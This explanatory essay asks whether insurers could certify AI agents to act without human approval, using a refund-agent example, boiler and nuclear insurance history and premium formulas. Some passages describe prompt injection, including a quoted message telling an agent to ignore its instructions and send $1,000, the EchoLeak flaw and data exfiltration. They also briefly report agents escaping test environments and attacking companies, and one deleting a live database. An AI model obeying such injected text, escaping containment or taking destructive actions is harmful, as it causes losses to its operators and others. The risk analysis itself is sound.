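# Can insurance markets certify when AI agents may act without human supervision?

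## What would it mean for an insurer to certify an AI agent?

Under a proposal for certification by insurance, an AI agent may act without human supervision once an insurer has agreed to pay for the losses it causes. An AI agent is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out and then acts, for example by placing orders, moving money or changing other software. Companies that use agents often have an employee approve the important steps. Supporters of the proposal include legal scholars, insurers and a startup that sells such cover. They argue that an insurer would judge when the employee's approval is no longer needed more honestly than a paid auditor would, because the insurer's own money is at risk.

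### An agent that issues refunds

An online retailer might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, such an agent has three components. A large language model reads customers' messages and chooses each next step. Tools are software the model can call to look up an order or send a payment. Written instructions set out the retailer's returns policy. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model looks up the order, checks the complaint against the policy and calls the refund tool.

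If an agent needs human approval to issue a refund, the model can select the refund, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains. Without that requirement, the refund goes out at once. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the "information risk" of a system that only recommends from the "action risk" of one that executes. The same model may be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system.

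The refund agent could misread the returns policy and pay ineligible customers for weeks before anyone noticed. A fraudster could also write to it directly. OpenAI's guide includes an example message in which the writer tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. OpenAI advises companies to require human oversight of large refunds and payments until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, but it doesn't say how much confidence is enough or who should decide. Certification by an insurer is one way to settle both questions.

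*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does. "Unsupervised operation" here means that an agent acts without a person approving each consequential step before it takes effect, so someone who reads the logs the next morning does not count as a supervisor. Feng and colleagues also warn of "rubber stamping", in which users lose interest and approve actions with less care. A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds an hour may catch very little, and an unsupervised agent would replace that clerk rather than an ideal one.

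Companies keep the clerk's sign-off partly so that someone remains accountable for a costly mistake, as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Providers of AI systems often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage, and the retailer cannot legally blame the software. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, cited in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, hold that AI agents lack intentions, so responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for.

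### How a policy would cover it

An insurance policy moves part of that loss to the insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss that users of agents need to cover. First-party losses fall on the policyholder's own money, data or operations, such as when the agent pays refunds that nobody was owed. Liability losses arise when the agent harms somebody else, who then sues.

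Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose that the retailer has a 2% chance each year of one serious refund failure, which would cost it $500,000. It buys a policy with a deductible of $50,000 (the first part of any loss, which the retailer bears) and a limit of $1 million (the most the insurer will pay). For a loss *S*, a deductible *D* and a limit *C*, the insurer pays

min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*).

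The insurer would therefore pay the retailer $450,000 for the $500,000 failure. If the failure cost $3 million instead, the insurer would pay $1 million and the retailer would bear the other $2 million.

A 2% chance of paying $450,000 costs the insurer $9,000 a year on average, and the premium, which is the price of the policy, has to be higher than that. Xu and colleagues write it as

*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*).

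Here E[*L*] is the average payout, *θ* is a proportional margin added to it, and CVaR₉₅ is the average payout in the worst 5% of cases. The last term is a charge for the risk of a very large payout, scaled by *λ*. The retailer has a claim in 2% of years, so the worst 5% also includes 3% without one, and CVaR₉₅ is $180,000. With *θ* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.01, the premium is $12,600.

The insurer can offer this price because it sells many such policies, a practice known as pooling. One retailer loses either nothing or half a million dollars. An insurer with 1,000 similar customers can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $9 million, and collects $12.6 million in premiums, enough to pay 28 claims. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed 28 in roughly one year in thirty, and the insurer must then draw on its capital, the money it holds in reserve for bad years. Capital is scarce, and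 Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that this limits how much risk insurers can take on, since volatile losses require a larger reserve. An insurer can also pass on part of its losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

An insurer's calculations depend heavily on losses being independent of one another. If hundreds of retailers share one model, a single fault in it could produce hundreds of claims in a week. Insurers have formal tests for whether a risk is suitable for insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them into six, including that losses happen by chance and that someone can estimate their probability and size.

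Xu and colleagues call automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of the premium, the controls and the remaining risk. If the retailer pays clerks $60,000 a year to approve refunds, it could replace them with unsupervised operation for $23,600: $10,000 for spending caps and logs, $12,600 for the premium, and $1,000 for the average yearly cost of the deductible. The retailer would therefore stop requiring human approval for refunds.

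### Why trust the insurer's judgment?

So far the insurer has only made unsupervised operation affordable. Supporters argue that its incentives also suit it to certify the agent. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this argument most clearly. Weil, a law professor, writes about the developers of the most advanced models, but the reasoning also applies to a retailer's agent. An insurer that charges too little for a risk loses money on claims, and one that charges too much loses the customer to a competitor, so it makes money by judging risk accurately. Because its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, it also has a reason to keep watching the customer and to demand repairs when it finds a problem.

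Weil contrasts this with an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. Such an auditor depends on repeat business, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one, as issuers of securities shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Good experimental evidence shows that this kind of payment corrupts audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers then randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, rechecked a fifth of their readings and later added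 a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one.

The experiment supports only half of Weil's argument. It shows that auditors bias their reports when the audited firm picks and pays them, but the remedy in Gujarat did not involve insurance. A regulator could try the same remedy on auditors of AI agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case for outside auditors because their business depends entirely on their reputation, provided that someone manages their conflicts of interest. An insurer also has a conflict, since its customer chooses and pays it, but it may later have to pay claims. Weil's argument therefore holds only for harms that lead to claims the insurer must pay and can pay. Weil accepts this limit, writing that the insurer has no more at stake than a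 paid auditor in extreme and very unlikely catastrophes.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues apply the argument to agents. They write that firms selling assessments of AI systems have a reputation to protect but no financial stake in proportion to the risk they assess. Insurers do have such a stake, and would use those same firms to screen out careless customers. Insurability then "becomes a mark of confidence in the technology and its management systems". In the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that a small AI vendor needs insurance to win contracts with large companies, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

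All three work or consult for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup among the proposal's supporters. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also has several co-authors who work for insurers or brokers. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some people in the industry have questioned AIUC's warnings about unpriced AI risk because the company would profit from a market for specialist cover. These financial interests are a reason to want evidence beyond the argument from incentives, though they don't refute the proposal.

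### Evidence, condition or incentive

Discussions of AI insurance tend to conflate three claims that can be true or false independently, and each requires different evidence.

One meaning is that insurance is **evidence of safety**, because an insurer that accepts an agent at a low price expects it to be unlikely to cause large losses. A researcher could test this by comparing premiums and refusals with the losses that followed, including harms that never led to a claim. Trout's article on healthy insurance markets gives an example from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. This is encouraging, but it is a single estimate for a whole industry, and certification would require insurers to distinguish the risk of one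 agent from that of another. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* also raises the question of independence when the same company tests the agent and sells the policy.

An insurer's acceptance also means little unless we know the price. Suppose the refund agent had a 6% chance of serious failure each year instead of 2%. The same formula gives a premium of $36,900, and the full cost of unsupervised operation rises to $49,900, which is still less than the clerks cost. The insurer would still be glad to sell the policy, and the retailer would still be glad to buy it.

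A different claim is that insurance should be a legal condition for letting an AI agent act without supervision. Weil wants the state to require developers of frontier models to carry liability insurance. Officials would set the minimum amount and check that insurers are solvent, but leave the technical judgment to the insurers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which insurers refuse to cover any system without a certificate, making it commercially unusable. Insurance can work as a condition even where no statute requires it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload without insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted.

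The success of such a rule would depend on whether victims were compensated, whether companies could buy enough cover, and whether safe agents went unused because nobody would insure them. The rule can be worthwhile even if insurers are poor judges of individual agents. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, for example, though people don't treat a policy as proof that a driver is careful.

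Another claim is that insurance gives companies an **incentive to take care**. To do so, it must overcome moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. Those efforts include deductibles, premiums that vary with risk, monitoring, and refusal to insure. He writes that everyone agrees this sometimes happens but disagrees about how often, how strongly and under what conditions. Testing the claim requires comparing the harm insured companies cause with the harm the same companies would cause without insurance, when only lawsuits, customers and self-interest restrained them. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not settle it, because careful companies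 may be more likely to buy insurance.

In a small study, Xu and colleagues showed that pricing risk accurately does not by itself prevent losses. They took 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents and assigned each a dollar loss using fixed rules based on public incidents. More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, since a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. When they used the same information to stop or review risky runs before the damage occurred, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. Because the dollar figures do not come from real insurance claims, the study is better evidence that intervening early reduces losses than of how much it reduces them.

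Insurance could also discourage excess without revealing anything about a particular agent. In the article on healthy markets, Trout argues that insurers who cannot tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one may still restrain the industry, because premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity.

### What the insurer would have to decide

Certification depends mostly on the claim about evidence, and it requires a much more specific judgment than "this company is a good risk". The "autonomy certificate" described by Feng and colleagues could serve as a template. A third party, which could be a for-profit company, would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with a reasoned case about its behaviour, and the third party would run private tests. A change to the agent or its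 surroundings, such as a new tool that can alter a database, could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The certificate describes how independently an agent behaves, so an insurer would also have to judge what that independence is likely to cost.

The task has to be specific too. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task and bounded permissions, because its runs can then be compared. This excludes a general-purpose agent with open-ended access. For the retailer, an adequate certificate might allow one version of the agent to send refunds without approval for six months. Refunds would be limited to $200 each and $5,000 a day in total, and would have to go to the card that paid for the order. The certificate would also state the premium, deductible and limit at which the insurer accepted the risk,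 and it would lapse if the retailer changed the model or raised the caps.

An insurer that has never considered an agent has not certified it, even if its policy turns out to cover a loss the agent causes. Ordinary commercial liability policies, Weil notes, run from year to year and cover a company's operations as a whole. A retailer could hold one for years without its insurer knowing that an agent was issuing the refunds. Even specialist cyber insurers are still adapting. Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after AI agents escaped test environments and attacked companies.

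## Have insurers ever decided whether a dangerous machine may run?

The steam boiler is the closest historical precedent for certifying an AI agent through insurance. If a boiler's shell gives way under pressure, it can bring down the building above it. From the 1850s, private bodies in Britain sent engineers to examine boilers, and soon insured them too. American states and cities later accepted insurers' inspections in place of their own. Nuclear plants, by contrast, ran even though private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident.

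### Boilers in Victorian Britain

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. Early in the next century, engineers began to use pressures above 30. The historian Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines. Many boilers were badly made, and many of their operators knew little about steam. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

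In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users formed an association in Manchester to inspect members' boilers. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and the inspectors only gave advice. The association refused to sell insurance because its committee thought insurance would make owners careless. Some owners stayed away because this meant the association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. From 1859 rival companies offered inspection and insurance together, and they took so much business that in 1864 the association agreed to accept financial liability for the boilers it inspected. The customers who preferred this arrangement shared Weil's view of auditors.

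However, an insurer's stake was sometimes too small to make it inspect carefully. Owners often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, as a cheap way to get an inspection, and the insurer sometimes decided that the inspection wasn't worth the trouble. Similarly, an insurer whose policy on the retailer's refund agent had a limit of $10,000 would have little reason to spend $20,000 on testing the agent.

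Boiler insurers also could not stop an owner from running a dangerous boiler. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that when a boiler failed inspection, his company could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept running boilers the company would no longer insure, sometimes with disastrous results. His colleague Henry Hiller described owners who would not halt production to let an inspector inside the boiler. The company then had to drop the customer or accept a more limited external inspection. Hiller estimated that independent inspectors saw fewer than 20,000 boilers, at most a fifth of those in the country.

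In 1869 and 1870, members of Parliament introduced bills to make boiler inspection compulsory, but both failed. Bartrip thinks that lobbying by the private inspection bodies probably defeated the first. The parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, rejected compulsion in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Trade unions blamed misuse for most explosions, so they wanted the state to examine and certify boiler attendants. They complained that employers opposed this because it would raise wages, and that insurers opposed it because they would lose policies. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

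Deaths fell anyway, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to between 24 and 33 a year in 1883–85, while the use of boilers grew. Insurers may have contributed to the decline. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but a witness suggested to the committee that the companies paying for inspection were the ones that already looked after their boilers. Manufacturers were also replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel and adopting better methods of riveting. Bartrip finds the decline difficult to explain. He is more certain that private inspection never controlled explosions in the preceding decades because owners could go without it.

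Owners had little to fear from the courts either. Under the doctrine of common employment, an injured worker could not recover damages from the employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. One boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that its customer will never have to pay for. According to Trout's article on healthy insurance markets, insurers in the United States sent in inspectors and safety engineers after the law clearly made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Technology also improved over that period, so the insurers' work can't account for the whole fall.

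### Where the insurer's certificate replaced the state's

In America, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) began combining inspection with insurance in 1866. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* says that boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, and that factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. HSB claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers.

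Early insurers liked to advertise their results. An insurer's report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from April 1869, mentions slight damage to one of the 2,500 boilers in the company's care that month. Britain had about 48 recorded explosions a year in the 1860s, among an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The insurer's report proves very little, because at that rate 2,500 ordinary boilers would have produced an explosion only once every 10 to 20 months.

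American insurers gained legal recognition that their British counterparts lacked, and in Philadelphia they came about as close as any insurer has to deciding that a dangerous machine may run. Under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Acceptance of certificates of steam boiler insurance company*, the city's chief inspector is "authorized and required" to accept the insurer's certificate in place of the official examination. An owner who holds the certificate, with the inspector's endorsement or receipt, is exempt from the penalties for running an unexamined boiler.

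Other states delegate less. Under the law published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the state carries out the first inspection of an insured boiler, then exempts it from further state inspections as long as the owner keeps it insured, registered and on the legal inspection schedule. The insurer must notify the state in writing that it has taken on the boiler. New York's statute, published by the State Senate, also exempts boilers that an authorised insurer inspects, subject to conditions. In North Carolina, the insurer HSB carries out the legally required inspections even for the state's own boilers, according to *Boiler and Machinery* from the North Carolina Office of the State Fire Marshal.

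This is mostly a convenience for the owner. The insurer FM includes the inspections in its cover and notes in *Jurisdictional inspections* that customers then needn't pay the authorities for them. The public gains more from the legal duty to have the boiler inspected. The National Board's *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel* legislation, a model for states to adopt, warns that safety guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". An American owner must have the boiler inspected whether or not it is insured, so a good accident record under these laws is evidence for compulsory inspection at least as much as for insurance.

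### Leaving the boiler unattended

An inspection certificate means that a boiler is sound enough to run, not that it can run unwatched. Public officials and owners have usually decided whether somebody has to watch it, and that decision is closer to the question about AI agents.

From 1949 to 2022, Tennessee required an attendant to check a large boiler every 20 minutes. In 2022 the state's own boiler staff asked for a change, arguing that modern boilers need less watching, and the Tennessee Board of Boiler Rules' *Boiler Attendant Requirements* (2022) allowed hourly checks if the attendant logs each one.

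A company that wanted more freedom than the 20-minute rule allowed could apply for a variance. The Tennessee Department of Labor's *What is a Boiler Attendant Variance Request?* describes the procedure. The company submits ten copies of its operating manual 45 days before a board meeting and makes its case in person. The board then grants the request, denies it, or approves it conditionally. If the approval is conditional, the chief boiler inspector arranges an on-site audit. An approved manual is valid for three years.

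Inspectors have more say when an owner requests a related variance, which allows more time between internal inspections. Under the Tennessee Board of Boiler Rules' *Guide for the Extension of Boiler Internal Inspections* (2014), the applicant should first get the agreement of the agency that inspects the boiler, which is often an insurer. The board still decides. If the boiler later fails an external inspection, the owner loses the variance and must shut the boiler down for an internal inspection.

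Britain leaves the level of supervision to the owner or user of the boiler, who must base it on a detailed risk assessment. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) describes five levels:

| Type of supervision | Where the trained operator must be | What else the guidance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Beside the boiler at all times | Nothing further; this level suits very basic controls |
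| Fail safe and alarm | On site, within five minutes of the boiler house | Automatic safe shutdown after any malfunction |
| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Visiting at least daily | A trained person on site to answer alarms |
| Remotely monitored fail safe | Visiting at least daily | Advanced controls and a trained person at a remote monitor |
| Remotely continuously monitored | Visiting at least every 72 hours | Automatic water checks, and shutdown if the monitoring link fails |

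The person answering alarms at the third level may need to know only which red button to press and whom to call. But at every level, a competent operator must be present when the boiler starts from cold or restarts after a safety lockout. The association says the 72-hour arrangement is extremely rare because it is expensive and the risk assessment often reveals unexpected problems.

HSE's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, attributes the increase in unattended boilers mainly to more reliable electronic controls. Insurers are still involved, since the law requires a "competent person" from outside the company to examine the boiler periodically. HSE's *Introduction to pressure equipment* gives the employer's liability insurer as an example of a competent person who can advise on safe operating limits. The examiner has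 a power that Thompson lacked in 1870. An owner who misses the examiner's deadline for a repair must stop using the boiler. But the examiner does not choose among the five levels, and the owner or user remains legally responsible whatever the examiner reports.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because nobody approves a boiler's individual actions, even when an attendant is standing next to it. The attendant resembles the observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme, who watches and can switch the machine off. The boiler rules govern how far away the attendant may go and for how long. The retailer instead wants to remove an approver, and it might still keep somebody on call for alarms.

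### Electrical goods

Insurers dealt with the next industrial hazard, electricity, by testing products before customers bought them. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, as Trout and colleagues recount, and property insurers paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. Unlike the boiler insurer, the laboratory can test a sample of a switch and expect the rest of the production run to behave in much the same way, so no inspector has to visit every house that has one. Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents, applied by accredited auditors, and suggest that insurers might make compliance a minimum requirement for cover.

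A switch's certificate does not cover the wiring an electrician connects it to. A laboratory that tested the refund agent's model would have the same problem, because the retailer adds its own instructions and payment tools afterwards.

### Nuclear plants and the limits of private cover

When the US government began to license commercial nuclear plants, electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. Trout describes this history in an appendix to his paper on regulation by insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved the problem by settling who would be liable for an accident, requiring plants to carry insurance, and providing government support for losses beyond what private insurance covered. Insurers pooled their capital in a joint body, American Nuclear Insurers, which sells policies up to a fixed limit.

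Critics of nuclear power have long argued that if the people who price risk for a living won't cover a plant in full, it is unsafe and the government shouldn't let it run. The usual reply is that insurers limit their cover because the worst accident would be so large, and that the limit is little evidence of how likely such an accident is. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident costing $100 billion happens once in a million years of reactor operation. The average cost is then $100,000 per reactor per year, which a power station could easily afford as a premium. But a pool of insurers with $1 billion to pay claims would still have to cap its cover at 1% of the loss.

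If the reply is right, partial cover is poor evidence that a plant is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the plant is safe either. A company that expects the government to pay for the worst losses also has less reason to prevent them, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard".

Within their limits, insurers seem to have judged nuclear risk well. A 1981 study used the premiums they charged to calculate the implied frequency of reactor core damage, and arrived at one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. The government's estimate, in the Rasmussen Report of 1975, was one in 20,000. Trout sides with the insurers on the basis of a 1992 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, that re-estimated the frequency from recorded events.

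Dividing a premium by the payout overstates the failure rate an insurer expects, because the premium also has to cover the insurer's capital and profit. For the refund agent, dividing the $12,600 premium by the $450,000 payout gives a failure rate of 2.8%, although the insurer expected 2%. A margin of that size could not explain the fifty-fold gap between the nuclear insurers' implied estimate and the government's. Even if the nuclear insurers had charged five times their expected losses, their implied estimate would have been one in 2,000, still ten times the government's.

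Certification requires insurers to tell safer plants from riskier ones, and some evidence suggests they can. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and gives it an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index, usually confidential, compiled by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The correlation is encouraging, though it shows that experts agree more than it shows that insurers can predict accidents. The insurers may also have gotten some of their information from the regulator.

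Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout's article on healthy markets gives insurers much of the credit, for their inspections, risk models and safety ratings. But their work supplemented that of a regulator with its own powers, so the fall in incidents can't show what insurers would have achieved alone. Insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which Trout takes as a sign of growing confidence. They remain cautious about the largest losses, though, and after inflation their maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

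### Why an inspector could vouch for a boiler

Boilers fail in ways engineers understand. The water runs low, the pressure rises too far, scale makes the metal overheat, or corrosion thins the wall. Much of this leaves physical traces an inspector can measure. Under Tennessee's guide on longer inspection intervals, applicants submit corrosion rates, the boiler's remaining life and tests of wall thickness. The boiler also stays much the same between inspections, and in Britain an owner must agree any modification with the competent person before making it.

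Nuclear plants are far more complicated, but they too stand in one place, and their insurers knew what kind of accident they were covering. Trout suggests in an appendix that knowing the kind of accident matters more than having a long record of losses. Life insurers had epidemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses, much as insurers had in the 11 September 2001 attacks.

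The refund agent has no physical part that an inspector can measure, like the wall of a boiler. The retailer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and a fraudster can send it a kind of message that no tester thought of. Shutting it down also helps less, because an agent that has been misreading the returns policy for two weeks has already sent the money, whereas a boiler that shuts down in time does no harm.

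Better testing might narrow some of these differences, but it would not give the insurer authority over the retailer. Thompson's inspectors could find that a boiler was dangerous but could not stop its owner from using it. American and British law later made inspection compulsory and gave inspectors' findings legal force. Without a similar law, or a customer or lender who required insurance, a retailer could run the refund agent uninsured if its insurer rejected it.

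## What makes a risk insurable, and which tests do AI agents fail?

Boiler explosions suited insurance partly because they usually affected one customer at a time. The Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out general requirements for an insurable risk in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and insurers still apply them to new hazards. How well an AI agent meets them depends heavily on how much harm it can do before a person intervenes.

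*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, lists nine criteria from Berliner for whether a risk is insurable. Five are actuarial: losses should happen by chance, the largest possible loss should be one the insurer can bear, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and customers should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market. The premium must cover the insurer's costs at a price customers can afford, and the coverage limit must be high enough to satisfy them. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

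*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts eight criteria because it lists public policy but has no separate entry for legality. It then condenses the eight into six tests:

- Losses happen by chance.
- Someone can estimate their probability and size.
- One customer's loss is independent of another's.
- The largest possible loss has a bound.
- The premium is acceptable to both sides.
- The policyholder does not cause losses deliberately or through carelessness.

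Neither of the longer lists includes independence as a separate criterion. Both include information asymmetry, the gap between what the customer and the insurer know, but it is not a separate test among the six.

### Chance and attack

Pooling only helps when losses are uncertain. If a loss is certain, the premium has to equal the loss plus the insurer's expenses, and the customer would do better to pay for the loss directly.

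Suppose the retailer's refund agent misreads "30 days from delivery" as "30 days from the complaint". Every late customer then gets a refund, so the overpayments are no longer a matter of chance. The uncertainty is whether the agent has such a fault and how soon someone will find it. A clerk would probably notice the pattern after a few cases. Without a clerk, the overpayments could continue for weeks, and the insurer would have to treat them all as one accident. The Geneva Association report adds that when nobody systematically validates a generative AI system's output, it is hard to tell whether the system's failures are random.

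Insurers cover burglary because a loss that someone else causes deliberately can still be an accident for the policyholder. Prompt injection is harder to fit under this principle. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or, for the refund agent, a scanned receipt. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made such an attack possible without the user clicking anything. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Hidden instructions can make an agent with all three send the private data to an attacker.

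Filters catch about 95% of known attack patterns, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The only dependable defence is to remove one part of the trifecta. A clerk who approves every outgoing message and payment partly does this by controlling what the agent can send. Without the clerk, the insurer may be covering a weakness that somebody will exploit as soon as it is worth the effort.

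The insurer can instead exclude prompt injection attacks. Xu and colleagues propose that policies not pay for harm from prompt injection unless the customer has followed specified controls on what the agent reads. If a retailer's policy excluded these attacks outright, the retailer could truthfully say that an insurer had accepted its agent, even though the insurer had never relied on the agent's ability to resist them.

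### Measuring a loss and proving its cause

An insurer needs the probability and size of losses to set a premium, and AI agents have a short record of both. The sizes also vary widely. CSIS lists a C$812 loss from a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes them all to AI systems that confidently generate false content, but that description fits two of them poorly, because criminals used the deepfake to steal from Arup and Anthropic's case concerned copyright. An insurer that covered only refunds would face a much narrower range of losses. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that an agent needs a defined role before anyone can price its risk.

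The Actuary's *Insights* warns that even within one role, a loss can come from an interaction that nobody foresaw. Human approval helps here because whenever a clerk rejects a refund, the retailer learns about a mistake without paying for it. Without the clerk, the retailer has to find mistakes in the logs or wait for the losses.

The insurer must also be able to establish that the agent caused the loss. Xu and colleagues build this into their estimate of the insurer's expected cost:

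*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[payout].

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, *ρ* is the share of the loss that the customer keeps in addition to the deductible, and E[payout] is the average payment after a failure. The factor *v*, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the records would support a claim that the agent was responsible. For the refund agent, with a 2% chance of failure, a $450,000 payout and *ρ* at zero, the expected cost is $9,000 if *v* is 1. If *v* is 0.5, it falls to $4,500, though the retailer loses just as much when the agent fails. A low premium can therefore mean either that an agent seldom fails or that its owner would struggle to prove the agent was responsible for a failure.

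Removing the human supervisor sometimes makes the cause of a loss clearer. If no clerk approved a refund, nobody can argue that a clerk's judgment caused the loss. Xu and colleagues consider a loss easy to verify when the logs show the agent making the harmful payment or deletion, and hard to verify when human and agent decisions combine or when prompt injection is involved.

### Keeping losses separate and bounded

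Pooling works when customers' losses happen at different times. A thousand clerks might all misread a new returns policy, but probably in different ways and on different days. A thousand agents built on the same foundation model, the general AI model underneath them, could all start making the same mistake right after an update. Trout and colleagues point out that employees fall for phishing too, but their minds aren't all updated and deployed at once. When staff at each retailer approve payments, different people have a chance to catch a shared fault, so removing that approval makes claims more likely to arrive together.

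The insurer also needs to know the worst loss it could face, because its capital is finite. For an agent, that depends on how quickly it acts, what each action can cost and how long it runs before someone stops it. An agent that sends ten $200 refunds a minute could pay out $5.76 million over a 48-hour weekend. With a cap of $5,000 a day, it could pay out only $10,000. The cap matters because an agent can do damage before an observer reacts. Xu and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI agent took nine seconds to destroy the live database that a company's business ran on.

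They also score how hard each type of action is to undo:

| Action | Irreversibility score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Changing a file with saved earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Adding a database entry that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Sending an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanently deleting data | 1.00 |

The model multiplies an action's other risk factors, including how many files or people it affects, by this score, so a fully reversible action carries no risk. A refund waiting for a clerk's approval would score close to zero because it has changed nothing outside the system. Once the agent can send the refund without approval, the score is 0.90.

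Xu and colleagues chose these values themselves, and a company with good backups could reasonably use lower ones. In their simulation, ignoring irreversibility lowered the correlation between the ranking of risky runs and the true ranking from 0.948 to 0.751, a far larger drop than ignoring any other factor caused. But they generated the data so that irreversibility tracked the true chance of failure, so this isn't independent evidence about real agents. The better argument for the scale is that several documented disasters with coding agents involved permanent deletion.

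### A premium worth paying

The premium must be high enough for the insurer and low enough for the customer. Removing human approval raises the expected loss, but it also saves money that can pay for the insurance. With the earlier figures, the retailer saves $60,000 a year on clerks, so unsupervised operation would remain worthwhile until the yearly chance of a serious failure reached about 7.7%. An agent can fail this affordability test because the clerks it replaces cost little, as well as because it is dangerous. If the clerks had cost only $20,000 a year, the same agent at the same premium would have cost more than it saved, even with a 2% chance of failure.

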